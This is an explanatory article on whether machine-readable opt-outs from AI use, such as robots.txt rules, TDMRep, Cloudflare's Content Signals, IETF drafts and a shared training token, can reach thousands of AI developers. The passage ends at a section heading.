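# Machine-readable opt-outs from AI use: whether they can work across thousands of developers

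## How web content reaches AI models and where a refusal can be stated

A machine-readable opt-out is a statement that software can read, in which a website owner or author refuses to let AI developers collect or use their content. It usually goes in robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website where the owner can ask some or all crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically and in bulk. Search engines have used them since the 1990s, and most site owners welcomed them because search engines send readers to their sites. AI developers now also use crawlers to gather text for training language models. This benefits site owners less, because an AI system can often answer a reader's question without sending anyone to the site.

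Opt-outs are one kind of consent signal, a machine-readable statement about whether others may collect or use some content. Although a few of these signals grant permission, most refuse it, so "consent" has a looser meaning here than in law.

In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the internet's long-term design, brought publishers, AI companies and engineers together to discuss such signals. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes a situation that satisfied nobody, in which a publisher had to find out how to refuse training at each company, then keep watch for new companies and changes of policy at the old ones. That is tedious with ten companies, but thousands of organisations build or run AI systems, and no website owner could name most of them. Whether a refusal can still work at that scale depends a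 good deal on how the content reaches them.

### Four routes for one article

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article on its website. The text can reach an AI system through the developer's own crawler, a dataset someone else collected, a search index, or a live fetch when a user asks a question.

The simplest case is the developer's own crawler. OpenAI runs one that identifies itself to websites by the crawler name GPTBot. It checks the newspaper's robots.txt for rules under that name. If the file disallows GPTBot, OpenAI takes this to mean that the site's content should not be used to train its models. Otherwise the crawler copies the article, and the company may train on it. After training, a refusal can no longer take effect. The model draws on everything it has learned at once, and according to Nottingham and Krishnan's report, nobody can exclude a single source when the model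 produces an answer.

Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the article, and the newspaper's owner can use a separate robots.txt entry, Google-Extended, to state whether Google may also use the text for its Gemini models. Google has no crawler called Google-Extended, so the newspaper's server log looks the same whether or not Google complies, and the owner has to trust that it does.

On the dataset route, one party reads the refusal and another trains the model. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away; its September 2026 archive holds 2.17 billion. According to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, filtered Common Crawl text made up 60 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The foundation's crawler, CCBot, reads robots.txt, and a refusal there can greatly reduce what it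 later collects from a site. The BBC's robots.txt refuses CCBot, and Search Engine Journal found just three records from bbc.com in the July 2026 crawl. Pages that CCBot collected before a site refused it stay in the older archives, which anyone can still download.

Other parties then filter the copies and train models on them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes one example. FineWeb is a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl, FineWeb-Edu keeps the part of FineWeb that a scoring model rates as educational, and developers train language models on the result. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, reports that most of the model's pretraining text comes from 104 Common Crawl archives, which run from mid-2013 to late 2024 and yielded 252.6 billion documents before filtering. If the river article appeared in 2015 and the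 newspaper first refused CCBot in 2023, the article may well be among those documents, and Olmo's developers had no need to visit the newspaper's site to get it.

Developers who use a copy of web content also may not know that its publisher has refused AI use. When Common Crawl (2025) published the legal opt-out requests it had received, it explained that many of its downstream users did not know about them. Developers can check for refusals later, as the makers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, did in January 2025. They re-read websites' robots.txt files and removed whatever was now disallowed from data going back to 2013. They had reason to check themselves because, according to *Apertus* (2025), datasets that apply such restrictions at all typically do so only at the time of crawling.

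A search index is a search engine's stored copy of the pages it has crawled. When a user asks about the river, an assistant can query the index and pass the article's text to the model along with the question. This is one form of grounding, which means looking up web content to answer a question rather than training on it. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to trace where the looked-up text comes from. They put 20 websites about invented people and companies online and served each visiting crawler its own version of the facts, so that one might read that Alice comes from New York and another that she comes from Los Angeles. Then they questioned chatbots about the sites. Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, ten repeated details that the researchers had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some of these chatbots,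 such as Gemini, belong to the search engine's owner, but others do not, and the researchers knew of no public documentation that Perplexity or Alibaba's Qwen drew on Google's results.

On this route, the search engine's crawler reads robots.txt, and that is the crawler the newspaper most wants to let in. Seiden and colleagues point out that an owner may have to leave search altogether to keep an article out of assistants that rely on someone else's index. The New York Times and three other American newspapers have instead sued Brave, alleging that the company sells scraped articles to AI firms and bypasses paywalls (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*).

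The remaining route is the live fetch, in which a user asks an assistant about the river and the assistant's software requests the newspaper's page at that moment. A program that does this is called a user-triggered fetcher, and OpenAI's is named ChatGPT-User. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites for a user, also click, fill in forms and buy things. Google lists its own as Google-Agent. Software fetching a page live can check the newspaper's current robots.txt at the moment of use, which isn't possible with training datasets and stored indexes. Companies disagree about whether the file applies to these visits. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates the visit, and Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them. PPC Land reports that Anthropic has committed to honouring the file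 with its equivalent, Claude-User.

Many owners want to block one route and allow another, so a single yes or no to "AI" would not express what they want. In a study of 70 large publishers, FT Strategies found that 39 fully block GPTBot while only 16 fully block OAI-SearchBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather pages for ChatGPT's search features.

### Requests, barriers and contracts

A line in robots.txt only asks AI crawlers to stay away, though people often call this "blocking" AI. The technical standard for robots.txt states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage to explain what its survey of robots.txt files can measure.

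A US court reached a similar view in December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's copyright suit against OpenAI. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI's crawlers had circumvented a technological protection measure when they ignored its robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign, because a crawler can get past it just by ignoring it (quoted in Sookman, 2025). Stein dismissed only part of the case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). His ruling concerned what counts as a technological protection measure under US law, not whether training on the articles infringes copyright.

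Access controls such as paywalls, login pages and firewalls can block a crawler even if its operator doesn't want to cooperate, provided that the site can recognise it. OpenAI's advice to site owners whose pages its crawlers fail to reach covers both robots.txt and access controls. The crawler stops at once if robots.txt disallows it, and a bot-protection service such as Cloudflare or Akamai may block it even if robots.txt doesn't. Mehri and colleagues note that a firewall may refuse a crawler that robots.txt allows, or admit one that it disallows, so robots.txt is an imperfect guide to what a site lets through. Neither robots.txt nor access controls affect copies that have already left the site.

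A licence is a contract in which the owner lets named parties use content in certain ways, usually for money. In *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, a running list for the trade publication Press Gazette, Tobitt (2026) tracks which news publishers have made deals with AI companies and which have sued them. Robots.txt files don't show these deals, so FT Strategies had to use public announcements to interpret the files it studied. A file that allows GPTBot could mean that the publisher has signed an agreement or is simply indifferent. In *Short Usage Strings for AI*, Thomson (2025) proposes new signals for stating how content may be used, but says the proposal does not aim to replace copyright licensing.

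A newspaper can state a refusal in robots.txt, put its archive behind a paywall and sell a licence to one AI company, all at the same time. Licences and barriers take more work as the number of developers grows, because each licence has to be negotiated and a barrier has to recognise each unwanted visitor. Publishing a signal such as robots.txt takes almost no effort, which is why people turn to signals when they think about thousands of developers. But a signal depends on the goodwill of whoever reads it, or on a law that obliges them to comply.

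### What silence means

Most websites publish no instructions about AI. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 (82.1 percent) named no AI crawler. Young software companies want attention and have little reason to refuse, so the share is probably lower among publishers. Even so, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the news industry standards body IPTC, shows that 259 of 509 sites block none of the 63 AI crawler names it follows.

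Whether a developer may use content from a site that states no preference depends on the default. An opt-out rule allows the use until someone refuses it, while an opt-in rule forbids it until someone agrees. robots.txt is opt-out, so a site without the file is open to every crawler. Copyright mostly works by opt-in, as participants in the Internet Architecture Board's workshop observed. European law makes an exception for text and data mining, its term for the automated analysis of content, which is allowed unless rightsholders opt out. This conflict between defaults is behind much of the publishers' anger. When the American trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter in 2026, it argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", as Search Engine Journal reported. On that view, publishers have no obligation to use robots.txt, and Common Crawl should have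 asked for permission.

The absence of an opt-out is also poor evidence of consent. Much of the web was written before language models existed, by people who could hardly have refused a use they had never heard of. The makers of Apertus, who took more trouble over refusals than most, treated a site's data as usable whenever its robots.txt file was unavailable, including when the site had gone offline. A newspaper that closed in 2019 and no longer has a website is therefore treated as willing, even though it has no site on which to post a refusal. An opt-in rule would make the opposite error by excluding abandoned pages whose authors would not have minded. It would also relieve owners of having to find out about developers, because developers would have to find them and ask permission.

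### Who the developers are

Many AI developers have neither their own crawler nor their own model. Developers fall into four layers, according to what they do themselves and what they take from others, and a refusal on the newspaper's website reaches each layer differently.

| Developers who | get web text from | and a refusal reaches them if |
|---|---|---|
| run their own crawlers | the website itself | the crawler finds a rule for its name or for all crawlers |
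| train on other people's datasets | archives such as Common Crawl, or subsets of them | the collector honoured it, or they check again before training |
| adapt an existing model | the original developer's training, plus data they add | the original developer honoured it, and they check what they add |
| only run assistants or agents | a search index or a live fetch, on top of someone else's model | the index operator honoured it, or their own software reads it when fetching |

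One company can operate in several layers. Microsoft runs the Bing crawler, but its Copilot assistant uses OpenAI's GPT models. The search company DuckDuckGo also uses GPT for its assistant, Duck.ai. It cannot control what OpenAI trained on, but it does control what Duck.ai fetches. When Seiden and colleagues took half of their test sites offline and put a robots.txt refusal on the other half, Duck.ai was the only chatbot that stopped repeating content from both groups, while 12 of the 18 continued to repeat content from both. The sites had been open for two months beforehand, so stored copies may explain much of the result even if no crawler broke a rule.

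Developers also need fewer resources to enter at the lower rows of the table. Crawling the web takes servers and bandwidth on a large scale, downloading a ready-made dataset takes much less, and offering an assistant takes little more than paid access to a model. The developers whom no website owner can name are therefore probably mostly in the lower rows, where a refusal reaches them indirectly, if at all.

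### What it would take to scale

An opt-out scales if it meets three conditions. The work of refusing must not grow with the number of developers. The refusal must reach every developer who would otherwise use the text, including those who only handle a copy. Enough of those developers must also obey it.

Rules that address crawlers by name take too much work to be practical. The list of 63 names that IPTC tracks is already long for a small newsroom, and it includes only crawlers that somebody has noticed. A rule for all crawlers takes one entry, but it also turns away search engines unless the owner writes exceptions. In October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared training token, a single robots.txt entry that a site can use to refuse AI training to all participating companies. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, says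 its main value is that it spares site owners an ever-growing list of names. She also points out that it has no equivalent for search or for the use of content when an AI system answers a question. The token would therefore reduce the newspaper's work without affecting the search index or the live fetch.

How many crawlers must honor a refusal depends on what the owner wants to protect. A newspaper that wants to reduce the load on its server needs only the busiest crawlers to comply. If it wants to keep an article out of every model, one collector who ignores the refusal and publishes the resulting dataset can defeat that aim. Developers who train on that dataset, and anyone who adapts their models, may then benefit from the article without ever having seen the newspaper's robots.txt.

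## How robots.txt works and why it must name each crawler

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt, formally the Robots Exclusion Protocol, in 1994. It remained an informal convention until September 2022, when *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) set it out as RFC 9309, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The standard addresses the problem that site owners may find it inconvenient if crawlers visit every page. It therefore covers which pages a crawler may fetch, and provides no way to specify what anyone may do with those pages afterwards.

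### From the file to a decision

A crawler that follows the standard requests the file from a fixed place, the site's address followed by /robots.txt. The file is a list of groups. Each group starts with the names of one or more crawlers, on lines that begin with "User-agent", and then gives rules for parts of the site, on lines that begin with "Allow" or "Disallow". Suppose the regional newspaper wants to refuse five AI crawlers, except on its press page, and to keep all crawlers out of its subscribers' pages. Its file might look like this:

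```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Bytespider
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Before fetching the river article at /news/river, GPTBot looks for groups that contain its name, ignoring capitalization, and finds the second one. (If it found several, it would merge their rules.) It then compares the article's path with each rule in the group. "Disallow: /" matches because every path starts with a slash, but "Allow: /press/" does not, so GPTBot may not fetch the article. Both rules match a photograph at /press/mayor.jpg, but the longer one, "Allow: /press/", takes precedence, so GPTBot may fetch the photograph. If a matching Allow rule and Disallow rule are equally long, the Allow rule applies.

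Then a sixth crawler appears, named DeepSeekBot. No group contains that name, so the crawler follows the group marked with an asterisk, which covers every crawler without its own group. That group blocks only the subscribers' pages, so DeepSeekBot can copy the river article and the rest of the news section while fully complying with the standard. The owner can add the name once somebody notices it. Even then, the new rule may take a day to work, because the standard lets crawlers reuse a stored copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours. OpenAI gives about the same delay for its search crawler.

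A crawler's request for robots.txt sometimes fails. If the server returns a status code in the 400s, such as 404, the file is missing or unavailable, and the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server returns a code in the 500s, which means the server itself has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. After a long outage, for example 30 days, it may treat the file as missing instead.

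These rules can have unintended results. A firewall may answer an unwanted visitor with code 403, "forbidden", and a crawler that receives a 403 when it requests robots.txt may treat the whole site as open to crawling. Mehri and colleagues received a 403 or a similar refusal from seven of the 600 startup sites in their sample. Eleven other sites served an ordinary web page where robots.txt should have been. Such a page contains no groups, so it doesn't restrict any crawler.

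When Koster and colleagues write that a crawler "must" do something, they mean only that it has to do so to conform to the standard, whose rules "are not a form of access authorization". They also warn that listing a private path in robots.txt shows everyone where it is. Some crawlers ignore robots.txt, but the newspaper's file would let DeepSeekBot in even if every crawler obeyed it.

### Refusing every crawler

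The newspaper could stop chasing names and refuse everyone:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

These two lines cover crawlers that don't exist yet, but they also block search engines' crawlers, such as Googlebot and Microsoft's bingbot. Fox (2026) points out in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that blocking Googlebot also blocks Brave, the search engine Anthropic's Claude uses to search the web.

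Few owners accept that loss. According to Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage*, which argues that Google should use separate crawlers for search and AI, almost no website disallows Googlebot entirely. Mehri and colleagues found no blanket refusals among the 569 startup sites they could assess, though startups have more reason than most to want visitors.

A more practical file refuses everyone and then makes exceptions:

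```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: bingbot
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

The exceptions work because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. So the owner has to repeat any general rule that should still apply to the search engines, in this example the rule for subscribers' pages.

Site owners can easily forget this and open pages by accident. Suppose the newspaper goes back to its first file and signs a contract with OpenAI that covers its articles but not its photographs. The owner takes GPTBot out of the list of five and gives it a new group with one rule, "Disallow: /photos/". The subscribers' pages remain closed to every other crawler, but GPTBot may now fetch them because the rule that closes them is in a group that no longer applies to it.

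An owner who blocks all crawlers with a list of exceptions has to name only the welcome ones. That list is shorter, but someone still has to maintain it, and a new search engine can't read the site until its name is added. Exceptions also can't allow one use and block another when the same crawler serves both. Google uses pages collected by Googlebot for ordinary search results and for AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search, so an exception for Googlebot allows both uses. Even without an exception, some Google crawlers may still read the site, because Google says that its special-case crawlers, such as AdsBot, may ignore robots.txt rules.

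### Names without crawlers, and companies with several

In an October 2026 video about the standard, Google said that robots.txt covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content, according to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). Illyes works at Google and co-wrote the standard. Yet since September 2023 Google has let site owners state a preference about use in robots.txt, through Google-Extended.

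Google-Extended only determines what Google may do with pages that Googlebot or another Google crawler has fetched, and has no crawler of its own. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), it controls whether Google may use those pages to train future Gemini models and to ground answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers. Refusing these uses doesn't lower a site's search ranking, but it also doesn't keep the site's content out of AI Overviews or AI Mode. Owners can limit that only with separate tags on their pages or by restricting Googlebot.

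Google does something similar with Googlebot-News, a name that controls what appears in Google News although Googlebot does the fetching. Names like these let owners use a file meant for controlling access to state how their content may be used, but they work only because the company has agreed to look for them. An owner can't invent a line that forbids AI training, because Google's parser drops lines it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). The shared training token is also written as a crawler name, but a group for all crawlers never matches it, and companies are due to start honouring it only in early 2027.

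Other companies run separate programs for separate purposes. Mehri and colleagues sorted the main names by role, and Google's own names fit the same scheme:

| Company | Training | Search | Requests from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
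| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | none listed | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| Google | Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others |

OpenAI treats each of its settings as independent, so the newspaper can refuse GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. If the newspaper admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both training and search, so the owner can't always tell from the server log what a visit was for.

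The separation gives owners more choice but also more names to track, and Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation shows how often these change. In March 2026 Google introduced Google-Agent, and in July it renamed the program that fetches pages for its NotebookLM research tool. On 23 November it added twelve names to its lists of crawlers and fetchers, explaining that none of the programs was new. Most of the twelve probably have nothing to do with AI training, but an owner who finds one in a server log has to look it up to know that.

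### The burden of 63 names

Crawler operators choose their own names, and RFC 9309 sets up no official register of them. Owners have to learn the names from companies' documentation, from their own server logs or from lists that other people compile, such as the 63 names that IPTC tracks. The share of publishers' sites that refuse a name falls steeply down that list, as a selection shows:

| Crawler name | Operator | Share of sites that refuse it |
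|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 38.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 37.5% |
| anthropic-ai | Anthropic | 34.2% |
| Google-Extended | Google | 29.9% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic | 18.3% |
| PanguBot | Huawei | 14.1% |
| DeepSeekBot | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Grok | xAI | 6.3% |
| Jetslide | Jetslide | 4.7% |
| bingbot | Microsoft | 1.2% |

Publishers have good reason to admit bingbot, and some other names near the bottom belong to news aggregators and feed readers that they may also welcome. A publisher that refuses OpenAI has less obvious reason to deliberately admit DeepSeek, yet IPTC's figures imply that at least six in ten of the sites that refuse GPTBot leave DeepSeekBot free to crawl. Most likely, the owners wrote their lists before they had heard of DeepSeekBot, or never heard of it at all. Fourteen percent of the sites that refuse GPTBot don't refuse ClaudeBot,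 though it belongs to one of the best-known companies.

The table also gives a rough idea of how many sites would admit a crawler that nobody has listed. Only a rule for all crawlers can refuse it. IPTC counts a crawler as refused whenever the file closes the site's root to it, so a site that closes its root to all crawlers would count as refusing Jetslide, unless the owner had made an exception for it. Only 4.7 percent of sites refuse Jetslide, which suggests that about 95 percent of publishers' sites would admit an unlisted crawler, including most of those that refuse GPTBot.

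Old crawler names stay in robots.txt files long after they stop being useful. Mehri and colleagues call anthropic-ai a legacy name, and Anthropic's current names are the three in the earlier table. Still, almost twice as many sites refuse anthropic-ai as refuse Claude-User. Naming only anthropic-ai does not stop ClaudeBot, which would follow the asterisk group because no other group applies to it.

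Many owners have probably copied their lists. Of the 250 sites that refuse at least one name on IPTC's list, 123 refuse more than 20, and few newsrooms are likely to have researched that many crawlers themselves. If the source is outdated or inaccurate, the copy will be too. Seven of the 63 names on IPTC's list, including AI2Bot and quillbot.com, contain a digit, a full stop or a space. RFC 9309 allows none of these in a crawler name, so software that applies its grammar strictly may fail to match the rule to the crawler.

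Similar crawler names can also lead programs to interpret a file differently. Apple has Applebot for search and Applebot-Extended for AI training. If a file named Applebot but not Applebot-Extended, the software that Mehri and colleagues used applied Applebot's group to both, which affected five sites. A program that compares whole names would instead apply the asterisk group to Applebot-Extended, so the same file could refuse AI training or permit it, depending on which program read it.

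### Rules for an address

A complete and current list of names would still cover only one web address. Google applies a robots.txt file only to the host, protocol and port where it finds the file. If the newspaper keeps its blog or archive on a subdomain, that subdomain needs its own robots.txt file. When another site republishes the river article, that site's file governs the copy, and the newspaper's refusal doesn't apply to it.

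The standard is also written for "service owners", the people who run a site. A freelance reporter whose article appears on a newspaper's website can't edit the site's robots.txt file, and neither can someone who posts a short story on a social network. The reporter could ask the newspaper to disallow AI crawlers from the article's path, but the newspaper may have sold a licence that covers the article. A photographer who sells one picture to forty newspapers would have to persuade all forty to disallow the same crawlers and keep their lists up to date.

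## Signals that name a use instead of a crawler

The newspaper's robots.txt let DeepSeekBot in because nobody at the newspaper had heard of it. This problem goes away if the owner can write a rule about what developers do with the content. "No AI training" applies to OpenAI, DeepSeek and a company founded next year, whether or not the owner has heard of them. Such a rule can also distinguish between uses that share a crawler, such as Google's ordinary search results and its AI Overviews.

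Standard robots.txt cannot express a rule about how content is used, as Cloudflare pointed out when it introduced its own signals. Several groups have designed formats that can. All of them require developers to run software that looks for the signal. They also require owners and developers to agree on what "training" or "search" means, which has proved harder.

### TDMRep

A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) for publishers who want to use the opt-out from text and data mining in European copyright law. The content's owner sets a value called tdm-reservation to 1 to reserve the right to mine the content, or to 0 to let anyone mine it.

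The owner can put this value in three places. One is a file named tdmrep.json, in a folder called .well-known at the root of the site:

```
[
  {
    "location": "/news/*",
    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "ADDRESS-OF-POLICY"
  }
]
```

This refuses mining of everything in the news section, including the river article. The second place is an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends along with a page:

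```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

A header also works for photographs and PDFs, which have no HTML code to edit. The third place is a tag in the code of a single page:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The tag suits an author who can edit a page but has no control over the server.

The optional tdm-policy entry links to a machine-readable document with the rightsholder's contact details and the terms on which a developer may mine the content. A rightsholder can therefore refuse mining and still invite developers to negotiate. But the value itself doesn't distinguish between kinds of mining. A newspaper that objects to AI training but welcomes a university's study of its vocabulary has to explain that in the policy, and a developer whose software reads only the number will see a refusal of all mining.

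### Content Signals, ai.txt and RSL

Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, published its Content Signals in September 2025. They distinguish three uses. "Search" means building an index and showing links and short excerpts, "ai-input" means giving content to a model while it answers a question, and "ai-train" means training or fine-tuning a model. The owner states a choice in one line of robots.txt, similar to the sample in Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray with a “Content Signals Policy*:

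```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Each signal can be "yes", "no" or absent. In this example the newspaper allows search and refuses training. It leaves out ai-input, so it has neither allowed nor refused the use of its articles in AI answers. The line doesn't change who may crawl the site. Cloudflare also supplies comments to include in the file. They define the signals in plain language and state that any "no" reserves the owner's rights under EU copyright law.

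Other formats combine preferences with licence terms. *AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) proposes a separate file in which owners can state preferences about training, scraping, indexing and caching, ask for attribution, and set rules for individual agents. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of web companies and publishers launched in September 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that links to a file of licence terms, including prices.

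Signals that name a use spare owners from tracking crawler names, but owners may have to track formats instead. IPTC recommended thirteen opt-out techniques to publishers in March 2026, including TDMRep tags, plain-language rights statements and firewalls. The European Commission plans a list of recognised formats, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, has been trying to agree on a single format.

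### Why the IETF has not finished

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 and gave it until September to deliver. The group divided the work into two drafts. The first is a vocabulary of uses that an owner can allow or refuse. The second covers how to attach these preferences to content, either in an HTTP header or in a new robots.txt line called Content-Usage. In IETF's *Content Usage Preferences* (2025), this line consists of an optional path followed by a preference. With the labels from the current vocabulary, the newspaper could write:

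```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

All crawlers may then fetch the whole site, but the newspaper refuses AI training on everything except its press page. The format also allows conditions. In an example from *Preference Signals for AI Data Use*, an owner uses a code from Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes standard copyright licences, to refuse AI use unless the developer gives credit.

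The vocabulary caused more trouble than the syntax. An early version of the IETF vocabulary had five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search, and AI inference, which means running a finished model. In September 2025 the group issued a last call for remaining objections before the draft moved on, and several participants objected to the whole approach. According to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the most important objection was that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". A preference about AI would resemble a preference about whether developers may use Python. Search engines use AI to process and rank pages, and other programs use it to translate pages or make them accessible to disabled readers, so a newspaper that refused "AI" could end up refusing all of these uses.

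After a meeting in Zürich, the editors proposed three categories based on purpose. "Foundation model production" meant training or fine-tuning a general model. "AI output" meant using content in an AI-based system to generate what its users see. "Search" meant AI output that links to the source and shows only verbatim excerpts from it. If a search engine shows the headline of the river article, a link and two of its sentences, that counts as search. If it writes its own paragraph from the article's facts, that is AI output but not search, even with a link underneath. The newspaper could allow search and refuse other AI output. On a strict reading, a machine-translated excerpt wouldn't count as search, because a translation isn't verbatim.

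The line between search and other AI output has been the hardest to settle, probably because so much money depends on it. If "search" includes Google's AI Overviews, a newspaper that wants visitors from Google must also accept answers that may make the visit unnecessary. If it doesn't, Google would have to leave articles out of the overviews whenever a publisher allowed only search. Cooper reports that after meeting in late August 2026, the group's members had nearly settled the definition of AI training and provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. They were still arguing about the broader category, variously called AI use, inference and grounding.

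The definition of training has narrowed. In a version of the vocabulary that expired in June 2026, Keller and Thomson defined AI training as applying machine learning to data to produce or improve a model for an AI system. Their definition of an AI system included systems that make predictions or recommendations, so training a model to rank search results could have counted. The later definition covers only generative models and excludes those used just for classification or ranking. A newspaper can now refuse training without interfering with how a search engine ranks it.

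Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents, lapse after six months unless someone renews them. specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt* records that the attachment draft lapsed in mid-2026 and the editors reposted it on 19 August. The vocabulary draft reached version 08 on 14 September, with three categories labelled train-ai, ai-use and search. Cloudflare's signals use ai-train and ai-input for the first two, so software looking for one spelling won't recognise the other. The group has sent neither draft to the committee that approves IETF standards.

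### The shared training token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, submitted a shorter proposal to the group. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, takes the one use whose definition was nearly settled and lets owners refuse it with existing robots.txt syntax:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line seems to name a crawler, but no crawler uses that name. Kelley calls it a policy token. Under it, "Disallow" means the owner prefers no AI training on the listed paths, and "Allow" means the owner favours it. The usual longest-match rule applies, so the newspaper has refused training on the river article and agreed to it for the photograph at /press/mayor.jpg.

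The token contains only letters, hyphens and underscores, the characters that RFC 9309 allows in a crawler name. Software that doesn't recognise it skips its group of rules, as it would for any unfamiliar crawler. Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the double-underscore prefix makes an accidental match unlikely in programs that match names loosely.

Content-Usage is harder to introduce, partly because Google's software drops unfamiliar lines. The new line would also create extra work in files that already name crawlers. Suppose the newspaper adds a Content-Usage line to its asterisk group, while GPTBot and four other crawlers have a group of their own. Those five would ignore everything in the asterisk group, so the newspaper would have to repeat the line in their group. With the token, the newspaper writes the preference once and leaves the other groups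 alone. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that this was one of Kelley's goals.

A participating company will therefore check the file twice. OpenAI's crawler first checks the rules for GPTBot to see whether it may fetch the river article. If it may, OpenAI then checks the token's group to see whether the newspaper objects to training on it. The second check doesn't limit crawling, so the newspaper's server may be as busy as before. Kelley writes that the token "is not a directive for crawling behavior", though a crawler that collects pages only for training may skip those it can't use.

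Kelley borrows the working group's definition of AI training, which is using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model. Looking up the river article to answer a question doesn't count. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", which TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* says sounds narrower. The difference could matter to the newspaper if a company fine-tunes a finished model on local news. Kelley's definition covers fine-tuning because it changes the model's parameters, but fine-tuning may not count as "foundational" training.

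If the newspaper's file contains only "User-agent: *" and "Disallow: /", the newspaper has asked every crawler to stay away, but under Kelley's rules it has expressed no preference about training. Kessler notes that the same is true of every robots.txt file published before the draft, since none contained the token. The opposite rule would be worse for many sites, although this one seems perverse for a site that wants nothing to do with crawlers. "Allow" under the token means consent to training, so if general rules counted, every site with the common lines "User-agent: *" and "Allow: /" would suddenly have consented.

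The four companies have made different promises:

| Company | Starts honouring the token | Its other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | has begun work, no date | existing crawler rules continue |
| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | existing crawler rules continue |
| Google | early 2027 | an explicit Google-Extended rule overrides the token |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027, as it crawls | a separate preference covers grounding |

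*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's plan to treat a refusal through the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended separately. Because Google-Extended also governs grounding in the Gemini app, a newspaper that only wants to refuse training may disappear from Gemini's cited answers too. It can stay in them by allowing Google-Extended, but then Google may also train on its articles. TechRadar, citing Search Engine Journal, reports that Google's documentation describes no way to control training and grounding separately.

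Microsoft lets sites refuse AI training, grounding or both and remain eligible for Bing's search results, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. Site owners set the grounding preference page by page, in a tag or an HTTP header. The DisallowExtended option keeps a page available to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but excludes it from the grounding services that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

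Microsoft is also retiring an older opt-out. Since 2023 it has treated two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on AI use, but it will stop doing so after 1 March 2027. Site owners can record a temporary preference in Bing's webmaster tools from 15 December 2026. A newspaper that added the tags three years ago and takes no further action will lose its opt-out.

Meta has not joined. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, called the signal "an important step", but the company has not committed to honouring it.

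### Arguments over the token

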